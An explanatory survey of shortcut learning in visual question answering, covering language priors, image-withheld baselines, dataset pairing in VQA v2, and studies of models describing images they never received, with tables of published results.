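# Debiasing vision-and-language datasets: whether rebalancing and adversarial filtering stop shortcut learning, and which social biases they leave

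## Visual question answering and how models come to answer without looking

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a written question about it, such as "What sport is the man playing?", and returns a short answer. Researchers use the task to test whether software can combine image recognition with an understanding of language. It also has practical uses, such as telling blind people what is around them.

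Many questions in visual question answering datasets have had a usual answer since the first large dataset appeared in 2015. A model that learns these answers can score well while making little or no use of the picture. Such a regularity is called a shortcut because it yields correct answers without the ability that the dataset should test. Debiasing a dataset means changing its examples so that the shortcut no longer works. "Bias" in this field also refers to how datasets portray women, men and people of different races, and models can learn both kinds of bias in the same way.

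### The first large dataset

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) uses 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, looked at each photograph and wrote three questions about it, 614,163 in all. The instructions asked them to stump a smart robot that could already name objects and recognise scenes, with questions that any person could easily answer from the picture. They also told workers to write only questions that need the image. Ten other workers then answered each question.

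In the open-ended format, a system answers without a list of options. If n of the ten workers gave exactly that answer, the system scores min(n/3, 1), so two matches score 0.67 and three or more get full marks. Exact matching is workable because 89% of the answers are a single word. The early systems, though, picked from the 1,000 most frequent answers, which cover about 83% of all answers in the data, rather than composing their own.

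The multiple-choice format gives 18 options, and the correct one is the workers' most common answer. The distractors, or wrong options, come from people who answered without seeing the picture, from a list of the ten most popular answers ("yes", "2", "white") and from answers to unrelated questions. Models can therefore also learn shortcuts from the options, which can contain a pattern even when the question does not.

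The best model in the paper scored about 58% on open-ended questions, against 83% for people. A version of the model with no image input still scored 50%. People answering without the image scored only 41%, so common sense cannot fully explain that version's score. It had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, from which it could learn what these particular workers tended to ask and answer.

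### The language prior

The language prior is how likely each answer is given the question alone, written P(A|Q). *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known figures for the 2015 dataset. "Tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that start "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that start "How many". For questions starting "Do you see a", a program that answers "yes" without reading further scores 87%. Some priors are weaker. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) reports that "white" is right for 23% of questions starting "What color are the".

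How well a model can answer from the question alone depends on the type of question, which a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show. Agrawal and colleagues broke down a simple model's scores by the opening words of the questions. On "Is there" questions, the model scored 86.50% from the question alone and 86.37% with the image, so the image added nothing. On "What sport" questions, the image raised the score from 37.96% to 81.12%. The model received only a coarse summary of the scene, which may be enough to recognise a tennis court but too little to find a small object.

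### Why the questions lean one way

Much of the bias towards "yes" comes from how people choose what to ask. People rarely ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" unless they have just seen one. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias and credit the observation to Zhang's group. Telling workers to write questions that need the image could not prevent it, because each question does need the image to be answered with certainty. The pattern exists only across the whole collection, so no individual worker could notice it.

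For *Visual Dialog* (2016), Das, Kottur and colleagues paired up workers to chat about COCO photographs, and the one asking the questions saw only a one-line caption. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers there, against 61.40% in VQA. Visual priming predicts a lower share when questioners can't see the image. The comparison is rough, though, because the questioners also had a caption to build on, asked ten questions in a row and were not told to stump a robot, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

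Priors come from regularities in the photographs as well as from priming. Zhang and colleagues point out that giraffes in COCO usually stand in grass next to a tree, so a caption that mentions grass and a tree will fit most giraffe pictures.

### Why equal totals do not help

Making "yes" and "no" equally common in the dataset as a whole leaves the shortcut in place, because it only evens out P(A), the distribution of answers regardless of the question. Goyal and colleagues found that in the 2015 data, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". The table below uses invented, rounder numbers to show what happens when one dataset contains two such questions.

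| Question | Images where "yes" is right | Images where "no" is right | Best answer without the image | Score without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock? | 90 | 10 | "yes" | 90% |
| Is the man standing? | 10 | 90 | "no" | 90% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | depends on the question | 90% |

The totals are perfectly even, and a program that always answers "yes" gets 50%. A program that reads the question gets 90%. In general, the best accuracy available from the question alone is

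Σ P(Q) × max P(A|Q),

where the sum runs over questions and the maximum over answers: take the commonest answer to each question, and weight it by how often the question occurs. P(A) does not appear in the formula. In the language of information theory, the answer carries one bit of uncertainty before the program reads the question and about 0.47 bits afterwards, so the question alone removes more than half of it. The score falls to 50% only when every row of the table is even. Both Zhang's group and Goyal's therefore balanced their data question by question.

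### Patterns in the dataset and facts about the world

Training adjusts a network to make fewer errors on its examples, regardless of whether it avoids them by using the image or the first three words of the question. Goyal and colleagues argue that the words are usually the simpler signal to learn from. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) reports that early systems often settled on an answer after processing half the question, and often gave the same answer when the image changed. Models with attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the image than others, were less likely to repeat an answer across images.

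Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish statistical from knowledge-based shortcuts that let a model answer without looking. A statistical shortcut is a regularity in one dataset's questions and answers. For example, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos of indoor scenes, have the answer "2". A knowledge shortcut is a fact that a language model learned in its earlier training on text. For example, the model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from the usual dimensions of refrigerators.

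Varying the size of a system's language model helps to tell whether it answers without the image by using world knowledge or by exploiting patterns in the benchmark's answers. Brown and colleagues show that scores without the image rise with the size of the language model on MMMU, which draws heavily on subject knowledge, but stay flat on VSI-Bench. This fits the distinction, since a larger language model has more facts about the world but no extra information about which answers VSI-Bench favours.

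Knowledge about the world and regularities in a dataset are not always easy to separate. "Bananas are yellow" is a fact about the world and also a regularity in any set of banana photographs. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) had already sorted a question-only model's guesses into common sense, such as brown for the colour of a cabinet, and accidents of the data, such as "11" for "How many bottles are on the desk?" Rebalancing can remove accidents like the "11", but not what a model learned elsewhere. This limitation matters more for current models, which have learned a great deal from other data, than it did in 2015, when systems learned most of what they had about questions and answers from the VQA data itself.

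Those models still rely on that knowledge when the picture contradicts it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports 2.12% accuracy when models had to count the legs of animals in images edited to show three or five. In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues ran a larger test with 554 pairs of images, one normal and one edited, for example to give a rabbit four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' errors on edited images, 77% gave the usual count for that animal or object, so poor counting is unlikely to explain most of them.

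In *CounterCount*, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, but blurring everything in the image except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The model therefore seems to default to the usual count when it recognises the parrot in the picture, whatever the question calls it. Such a model uses the image, but not the part that shows the answer. Withholding the image, the standard way to detect a language prior, would therefore not fully reveal the problem.

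Models also differ in the answers they give without an image. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models each question first without an image and then with an image that called for a different answer. Agreement between models on the no-image answer fell below 80%, so a test built around one fixed "common-sense" answer will misjudge some of them. When the image made the first answer wrong, GPT-5.5 still gave it in 26% of cases and the smallest open model in 72%. The paper concludes that scale does not solve the problem, although in every model family it tested, the largest version kept the wrong answer less often than the smallest.

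### How a stereotype gets in

A network learns about people the same way it learns about objects. If the training data mostly pair questions about bananas with "yellow" and questions about what a woman is doing with a narrow set of activities, the network learns both patterns as part of P(A|Q), the probability of an answer given the question, because both lower its error. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, make this connection and report that answers differ markedly between questions about women and questions about men.

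Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2018), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, looked for such rules in a trained model by recording the words of each question, the image region the model weighted most and the answer it gave, then searching for recurring combinations. They found rules such as "how many burners" leading to "4". "What is the man doing" led to surfing, skateboarding, snowboarding and playing Wii, while "what is the woman doing" led only to texting.

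The evidence for this vivid example is thin. At the frequency the paper lists, the texting rule is based on about four of roughly 214,000 questions, compared with 38 for the surfing rule. The rules also include image regions, so when the model answers "surfing" about a man, he may well be on a surfboard. The study does show that a single search of one model's answers finds both rules involving burners and rules involving gender.

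A photograph of a green banana can correct a model's assumption that bananas are yellow, if the model uses the photograph. Stereotypes are harder to correct in one respect, because some questions about people have no answer in the picture. Hirota's group give the example "What is the woman thinking?" and found that stereotyped answers cluster in such questions, where annotators fall back on their own preconceptions. The dataset then treats the stereotype as the correct answer, so even a model that used the image perfectly would gain nothing from it.

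### Biased training data and biased test sets

Brown and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that shortcuts can cause. In a training failure, biased training data keep a model from learning patterns that hold on other data. In an evaluation failure, the test set contains patterns that a model can exploit, so the score overstates what the model can do.

The 2015 dataset had both problems, and each hid the other. Its training and test questions came from the same process and had the same usual answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) argues that a model that memorises those answers does acceptably on such a test, and nobody can tell whether a better score reflects better use of images or better memorisation. Repairing only the test set exposes the model's reliance on memorised answers but doesn't remove it. If only the training data is repaired,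 the model may improve but could score lower on the old test because it no longer relies on the usual answers.

Researchers have tried three main repairs. Pairing, the method behind VQA v2, matches a question with a second, similar photograph for which the answer is different. Changed-prior splits, as in VQA-CP, redistribute existing questions so that the common answers differ between training and test. Adversarial filtering, whose standard example is the algorithm AFLite, repeatedly discards the items that simple classifiers predict most reliably.

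## Tests that take the image away

In a blind test, researchers withhold the image and count how many questions a system still gets right. The vision-blind gap is the score with the image minus the score without it. Blind tests differ in what the system receives and in whether it has trained on questions from the same dataset, and both differences affect what a high score means.

| Design | What the system receives | Training on the dataset's own questions | Where correct answers can come from |
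|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question | Yes, without images | Usual answers to each type of question |
| Options only | The answer options | Yes, without images or questions | Differences in how people wrote right and wrong options |
| Text model trained on the questions | The question and any options | Yes, after general training on text | Patterns in the dataset, plus facts about the world |
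| Multimodal model with the image withheld | The question and any options | None for the test, though earlier training may have included some of them | Facts about the world, common patterns in test questions, memory of the test itself |

### Baselines from 2015 and 2016

The early tests trained a model without images from the start. On DAQUAR, a small dataset of questions about indoor scenes, *Ask Your Neurons* reports 17.15% for a model that received only the questions and 19.43% for the best model with images. People who answered without the images scored 7.86%. They did worse than the question-only model, as on the 2015 VQA data.

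In multiple-choice tests, the answer options can also contain clues to the correct answer. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) built a simple classifier that takes an answer option, with or without the question and the image, and predicts whether the option is correct. They ran it on Visual7W, which gives four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. The classifier scored 52.9% from the options alone, 58.5% with the question added and 67.1% with the image as well, while people scored 96.0%.

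The high score from the options alone probably comes from how the wrong options were collected. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016), Visual7W's creators collected them by asking people to answer each question without seeing the image. The wrong options are therefore guesses, while the right one describes a real photograph, and a classifier can learn to tell the two apart without seeing the question.

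Much of what the classifier learned was specific to Visual7W. The version given the question and options scored 58.5% on Visual7W when trained on that dataset, but 41.1% when Jabri and colleagues trained it on the VQA data instead.

### The MIRAGE study

Modern multimodal models come already trained, so researchers can run a blind test by leaving the image out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with leading models from 2025. They use "mirage" for an answer that describes, with no sign of doubt, an image the model never received.

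To measure how often this happens, they sent models 200 open-ended questions with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate for one question and diagnosed a stroke for another. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The rate counts confident answers whether or not they are right, so it doesn't measure how well models score on benchmarks without images.

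Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover general subjects, and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

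The paper also states that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the number of points the images added. Its figures for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MicroVQA, the model answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly (32%) without images and 69% with them, a gain of about 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

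Some of the blind accuracy may come from memorization, because the questions are public and may have been in the models' training data. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about those datasets.

Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with a note saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the note in 23 and better with it in five. They suggest that a model that proceeds as if an image were present uses patterns that it doesn't use when asked to guess. This result comes from one model and one wording, and the paper describes its explanation as inference. The evidence is stronger that benchmark designers who look for guessable questions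 by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

A system can get a top score on ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without being able to read an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers. On test questions it had not trained on, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original text model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. Unlike the radiologists, however, it had seen many examples of how the benchmark pairs questions with answers.

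Commentators largely accepted the findings. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the paper "damning", and later research has mostly extended it. The 70–80% figure doesn't directly measure how much the image contributes, because some correct answers without it are lucky guesses, and a model given the image may use it even on questions it could have answered without it. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* overlooked both points when it concluded that the image contributed only the remaining 20–30% of performance.

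### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that scores 80% on a yes/no test with the images will still score 50% without them if it guesses at random, so it will appear to keep 62.5% of its accuracy. The VQA-RAD questions in the MIRAGE study are all yes/no, so chance accounts for part of that benchmark's high ratio.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, remove this effect with a measure called chance-corrected blind retention:

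(blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance).

Chance accuracy is 1/k for a question with k options and zero for a question without options, averaged over the benchmark. The coin-flipping model scores 0, and a model that does as well without the image as with it scores 1.

The correction can separate benchmarks that have similar uncorrected ratios. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The ratios were 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse before correction, and 0.27 and 0.66 after it. Most of the score the model kept on BLINK came from lucky guesses, whereas the text in MathVerse supplied much of what the model needed.

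The BLINK figure also reflects this model's poor score with images, which the two ratios imply was only about 1.3 times chance. If chance were 40%, for example, the model would have scored about 52% with the image and 43% without. When a model scores this close to chance, a difference of a point or two can change the corrected figure a lot.

The MIRAGE study did not correct for chance, but its published counts allow that correction for three models on three benchmarks. The table below uses a chance accuracy of 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two, based on the paper's description of their answer options.

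| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
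| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The average falls from 0.63 to 0.47. The effect MIRAGE describes is therefore real on these benchmarks but smaller than the headline suggests. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. It may have relied less on shortcuts, or it may have declined to answer more often.

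Even the corrected figure includes some correct answers that involve no understanding of the question. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) traced many of the scores that remained without the image to models repeating a single answer that happened to be common in the dataset. The formula sets chance at zero for questions without answer options, so all of those correct answers count as retained ability.

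### Low blind scores

On some recent benchmarks, accuracy falls sharply without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces one with 522 tasks about photographs and videos, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models write their own answers, and a grader checks them against a list of required points. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. Without the photographs and videos, the model scored 6.6%.

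Guo and colleagues ran each task three times. Without the media, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts. Many of the passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of or behind another boat. Random guesses on such a question would be right all three times one time in eight, so guessing would produce a few consistent passes. A few questions also gave part of the answer away. One asked what had created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, and the model correctly suggested a flood or mudflow.

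Better questions are probably not the only reason for the contrast with MIRAGE. This benchmark has no answer options, and its blind test told the model not to guess if it lacked information, whereas the main MIRAGE test did not mention that the image was missing. GPT-5.1's results suggest that such wording lowers blind scores, so GPT-6 Astra's 6.6% may understate how much it could have answered from the text alone.

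Results also depend on what replaces the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave five models an explicit "unknown" option. With no image, none of them ever chose it. When heavy noise covered the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, while the other three hardly ever did. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses blank, noisy and unrelated images because an image can be present and still be useless for the question.

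A model's blind score also depends on how readily it answers. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained models to report when an image was blank or did not match the question. The training reduced the share of such inputs that got mirage answers from 45–88% to 3–18%. Such a model would score much lower on a blind test of any benchmark, even though the questions would be just as guessable.

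### Whether a model with the image uses the shortcut

A high blind score shows that a system can get answers from the text, but the same system may reach those answers by looking when it has the image. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether something similar is true of natural language inference, a text-only task in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a standard dataset, a model given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both.

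Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that a simple model could solve through such patterns and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. In one, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding it through the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false. A model relying on the unchanged sentence alone would repeat its old answer and get every edited example wrong. The model given the full input got about three quarters of the 600 edited examples right, but only 42% for one type of edit. They conclude that a strong blind score is a warning sign that models might be ignoring part of the input, but that a separate test is needed to show that they are.

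Ye and colleagues found a similar result for images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers, once with the diagrams and once without. When tested with diagrams, the model trained without them improved by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 23.8 for the model trained with them. When tested without diagrams, the first model improved by only 4.4 points, so most of its improvement depended on having diagrams at test, even though it had seen none in this training.

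There is still good reason to suspect that models take shortcuts when they can. Training usually minimises a loss that measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues show that the best possible model without images has a loss only

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

higher than the best possible model with them. Here H is uncertainty about the answer A, Q is the question and V is the image, so the difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. In the invented example of the clock and the standing man, the question left 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Learning to look could therefore improve the loss by at most 0.47 bits per question, compared with one bit if the answers had been balanced. The stronger the language prior, the less a model gains in training from using the image.

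Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, which ranged from chest X-rays to scanned documents, adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. On 46.1% of questions, at least one of the five commercial models they tested was right without the image, but counting a success by any of five models makes it more likely that lucky guesses are included.

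Researchers can test whether a model uses a shortcut when it has the image by keeping the image and removing the shortcut. *SurgCheck* (2026) reworded questions about surgery to give fewer hints. For a model trained on surgical questions, scores on surgical actions and their targets fell sharply, to 29.7 and 36.9 out of 100 respectively. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) notes that its own rewording may also have made questions harder for unrelated reasons. But in *SurgCheck*, scores on two other kinds of question stayed fairly stable after rewording, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

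Another approach, used in *Seeing without Looking*, keeps the question but replaces the object it asks about with a different one in the picture. Six models still said the original object was there between 27% and 63% of the time. They may have relied on the rest of the picture, since a kitchen counter makes a toaster seem likely. As with the miscounts in *CounterCount*, a blind test would not isolate this failure.

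### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect shortcut use from a model's internal activity while it had the image. They labelled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage" if, without the image, it said it couldn't tell. They then trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict these labels from the internal activity.

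The wording of a question could reveal its label, so Ben-Levi and colleagues rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where the label changed. This gave them pairs of examples with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. On pairs from VQA-RAD, the basic probe was right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, where chance was 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probe was only modestly better than the text classifier in most comparisons. A probe that compared the network's activity with and without the image reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD, but its task was easier because the labels themselves depend on how much the response changes when the image is removed.

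Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, the question leads it to build a false image internally, from which it then answers. To tell which is more likely, they measured how much the question raises the probability of the correct answer:

log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

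The text helped the smaller model on MMMU-Pro (average 1.20) and MedXpertQA (0.30), but made the correct answer less likely on VQA-RAD (−0.41). GPT-5 mini classified about 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The paper argues that mirages on VQA-RAD probably involve false images, since the text offers so little help there.

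They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is indirect because nobody has yet changed the supposed false image inside a model and checked whether the answer changes. The labels are also uncertain, because a model can be labeled mirage-like even when it reads an X-ray correctly, if it would have guessed the same answer without it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that cleaning up a dataset's text can address answers that come from the text, but not false images, which the model invents from the question. Balancing the answers should still lower the score of a model that relies on false images, because one invented image can't match two photographs for which the same question has different answers. Balancing would not stop the model from inventing an image when an upload fails.

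### What a low blind score can miss

A low blind score does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with artificial versions of SNLI. In one, they added a code word to each sentence, chosen so that only the combination revealed the answer. For example, A with B meant that the second sentence followed from the first, and A with F meant that the two contradicted each other. A model that reads only one sentence can do no better than chance, but one that reads both can score 100% by memorising nine combinations, without understanding either sentence.

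The real dataset showed a similar pattern. A model that read only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, cutting the model's errors by 15%. For example, people in the training examples tend to smile at cameras, so the model learned that "The young boy is crying" probably contradicts a first sentence ending in "camera".

Image benchmarks can have shortcuts of this kind too. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, built a test of Polish language and culture, reworking or removing questions that models could answer from the text alone. They then tested models without the image and, separately, without the question. On multiple-choice items, GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% with the full input, 24.0% without the image and 47.7% without the question. A model got credit only if it picked the right answer in every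 rotation of the options, so random guessing would score 0.4%.

GPT-5.4 could therefore often find the right option by choosing the best match for the picture. This takes some visual ability, but it can bypass the cultural knowledge or reasoning that the question was meant to test. Withholding the image cannot reveal this shortcut, because the shortcut depends on the image. Jabri and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016. Their classifier scored 63.8% from the image and options alone, only 3.3 points less than when it also had the question.

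A blind model can also fail because it is not good enough at finding patterns. Jabri and colleagues tested two models on Visual7W, giving both the same questions and options without images. One that averaged the words scored 58.5%, while a more elaborate network that read them in order scored 52.9%. Anyone who had tried only the second model would have underestimated how well the text alone predicts the answers.

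## Pairing each question with contrasting images

Pairing works because a system that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both images, so it can be right about only one. Researchers built paired datasets first with clipart and then with photographs.

### Changing a scene until the answer flips

Zhang and colleagues worked with clipart because it is easy to edit. The 2015 VQA data included 50,000 clipart scenes, all built from one library of figures, animals and objects. "Yes" was the correct answer to about 68% of the yes/no questions about these scenes, and a network given only the question scored 78.9%.

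Some of this bias came from people's habits. Answering "no" to every question that starts "Are there leaves on" scores 98%, because people tend to ask about leaves when a tree has none. Some also came from the library, which contains no rain, so the answer to "Is it raining?" is always "no".

Workers on Mechanical Turk received a scene and a yes/no question, and changed the scene until the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers were instructed to make the smallest change that worked, trying expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and adding or removing things only if that failed. The question also had to make sense for the new scene, so for "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could make her stand up but not delete her.

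Workers made 15,623 new scenes, covering about half of the data. About 20% of the scenes in the new test set still had no partner with the opposite answer. For 6%, the library lacked what the worker needed, such as rain. For the other 15%, the ten people who later answered the question mostly disagreed with the worker's intended answer.

Zhang's group then trained three models on the original and the balanced data. The first received only the question, the second also received a summary of the whole scene, and the third received details of the objects mentioned in the question. The last column counts a pair as correct only if the model was right about both scenes.

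| Model | Training data | Original test | Balanced test | Both scenes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Original | 78.9% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Question only | Balanced | 60.8% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Whole scene | Original | 78.5% | 65.9% | 3.2% |
| Whole scene | Balanced | 69.2% | 71.0% | 23.1% |
| Relevant objects | Original | 79.2% | 68.1% | 9.8% |
| Relevant objects | Balanced | 72.8% | 74.7% | 34.7% |

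With the original data, the best model beat the question-only model by only 0.3 points, so seeing the scene seemed to matter little. With balanced training and test data, the difference was 11.3 points. Training on balanced data also lowered the best model's score by 6.4 points on the original test, where knowing the usual answers still helped.

Much of the question-only model's 63% on the balanced test comes from VQA's scoring rule, which can give full marks to both "yes" and "no" when the ten people answering a question disagree. The score therefore makes the remaining shortcut look larger than it is. Always answering "no" scored 63.9%, slightly more than the trained model.

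### Finding a second photograph

Workers could not edit photographs in this way, so for VQA v2 Goyal and colleagues had them search for a suitable partner among existing ones:

1. An image-recognition network converted each COCO photograph into a list of numbers, and a program used these to find its 24 most similar photographs.
2. A worker saw the question, the original answer and the 24 photographs, and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer.
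3. Ten other workers answered the question about the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one.

A question makes sense for a photograph only if what it assumes is true of that photograph. "What is the woman doing?", for example, needs a photograph with a woman in it. When the second photograph in a pair is chosen from ones similar to the first, a system has to notice the detail that changes the answer.

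The finished dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original. The entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average across question types. "Baseball" narrowly overtook "tennis" as the most common answer to "What sport" questions, and less common sports such as skiing and surfing made up a larger share of answers.

Goyal and colleagues tested existing models in four conditions. MCB, the best of them, had won the 2016 VQA Challenge. HieCoAtt uses attention over both the image and the question, and the simple image model came out with the 2015 dataset.

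| Model | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained on balanced data of the original size, tested on balanced | Trained on all balanced data, tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| Simple image model | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
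| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| MCB minus question only | 12.2 points | 12.8 points | 14.6 points | 16.1 points |

The question-only model scored 6.8 points lower on the balanced test than on the original, and MCB scored 6.1 points lower. The new photographs may be harder to interpret, but that cannot affect the question-only model, which receives no images. The similar drops therefore suggest that MCB mainly lost points it had been getting by giving the usual answer to a question.

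The third column matters because the full balanced set is much bigger, and more data usually helps. With the amount of data held roughly constant, balancing raised MCB by 1.9 points and the question-only model by 0.1. This is the clearest sign in the table that balanced training made models use the image more. The larger set added another 3.1 points for MCB, but it also raised the question-only model by 1.5, so some of that gain did not come from using images.

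The benefit also depended on the kind of question. With a training set of the original size, balancing raised MCB's accuracy from 70.4% to 74.9% on yes/no questions and from 31.6% to 34.7% on questions answered with a number. Accuracy on all other questions fell slightly, from 47.9% to 47.4%.

Even after balanced training, HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9% after training on the original data. It got both right in 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5%.

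### What stayed unbalanced

For 22% of the original questions, workers found no suitable partner among the 24 photographs. Sometimes the object the question asked about was so small that similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases the alternative was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow or a woman who is flying. Searching more photographs would have helped with some questions, but COCO may not contain any photographs of a flying woman. Pairing leaves some of the strongest priors in place because photographs that contradict them are so hard to find.

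For about 9% of questions, the ten new answers agreed with the original one, either because the worker who chose the photograph had made a mistake or because people interpreted the image differently.

A simple calculation shows how much this leftover bias can be worth. Suppose that 78% of the yes/no questions in a test are perfectly paired and the other 22% always have their usual answer. A guesser who knows the usual answers would score

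0.78 × 50% + 0.22 × 100% = 61%.

In VQA v2 itself, a paired question appears twice and an unpaired one once, so pairs count for more. If 100 questions produce 78 pairs and 22 single items, the guesser gets 100 of 178 items right, or 56%. If the usual answer is correct for both photographs in 9 of those pairs, the guesser gets 109 right, which brings the score back to 61%.

On the official VQA v2 test, always answering "yes" scores 61.2% on yes/no questions. This matches the calculation only by coincidence, because partial credit for disputed answers raises the real figure and the 22% covers questions of every kind. A trained question-only model scores 67.0%. MCB scores 78.8% on those questions, which is about 29 points above a coin toss but only about 12 above the question-only model. Later researchers dealt with the remaining priors by splitting VQA v2 differently between training and test.

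### Thinning out the common answers

Pairing needs a worker for every question. Hudson and Manning avoided this in GQA, a dataset from 2019. According to the survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022), rules generate GQA's questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph, their properties and how they relate to each other. This produces more questions than the dataset needs, so Hudson and Manning could balance the answers by discarding some.

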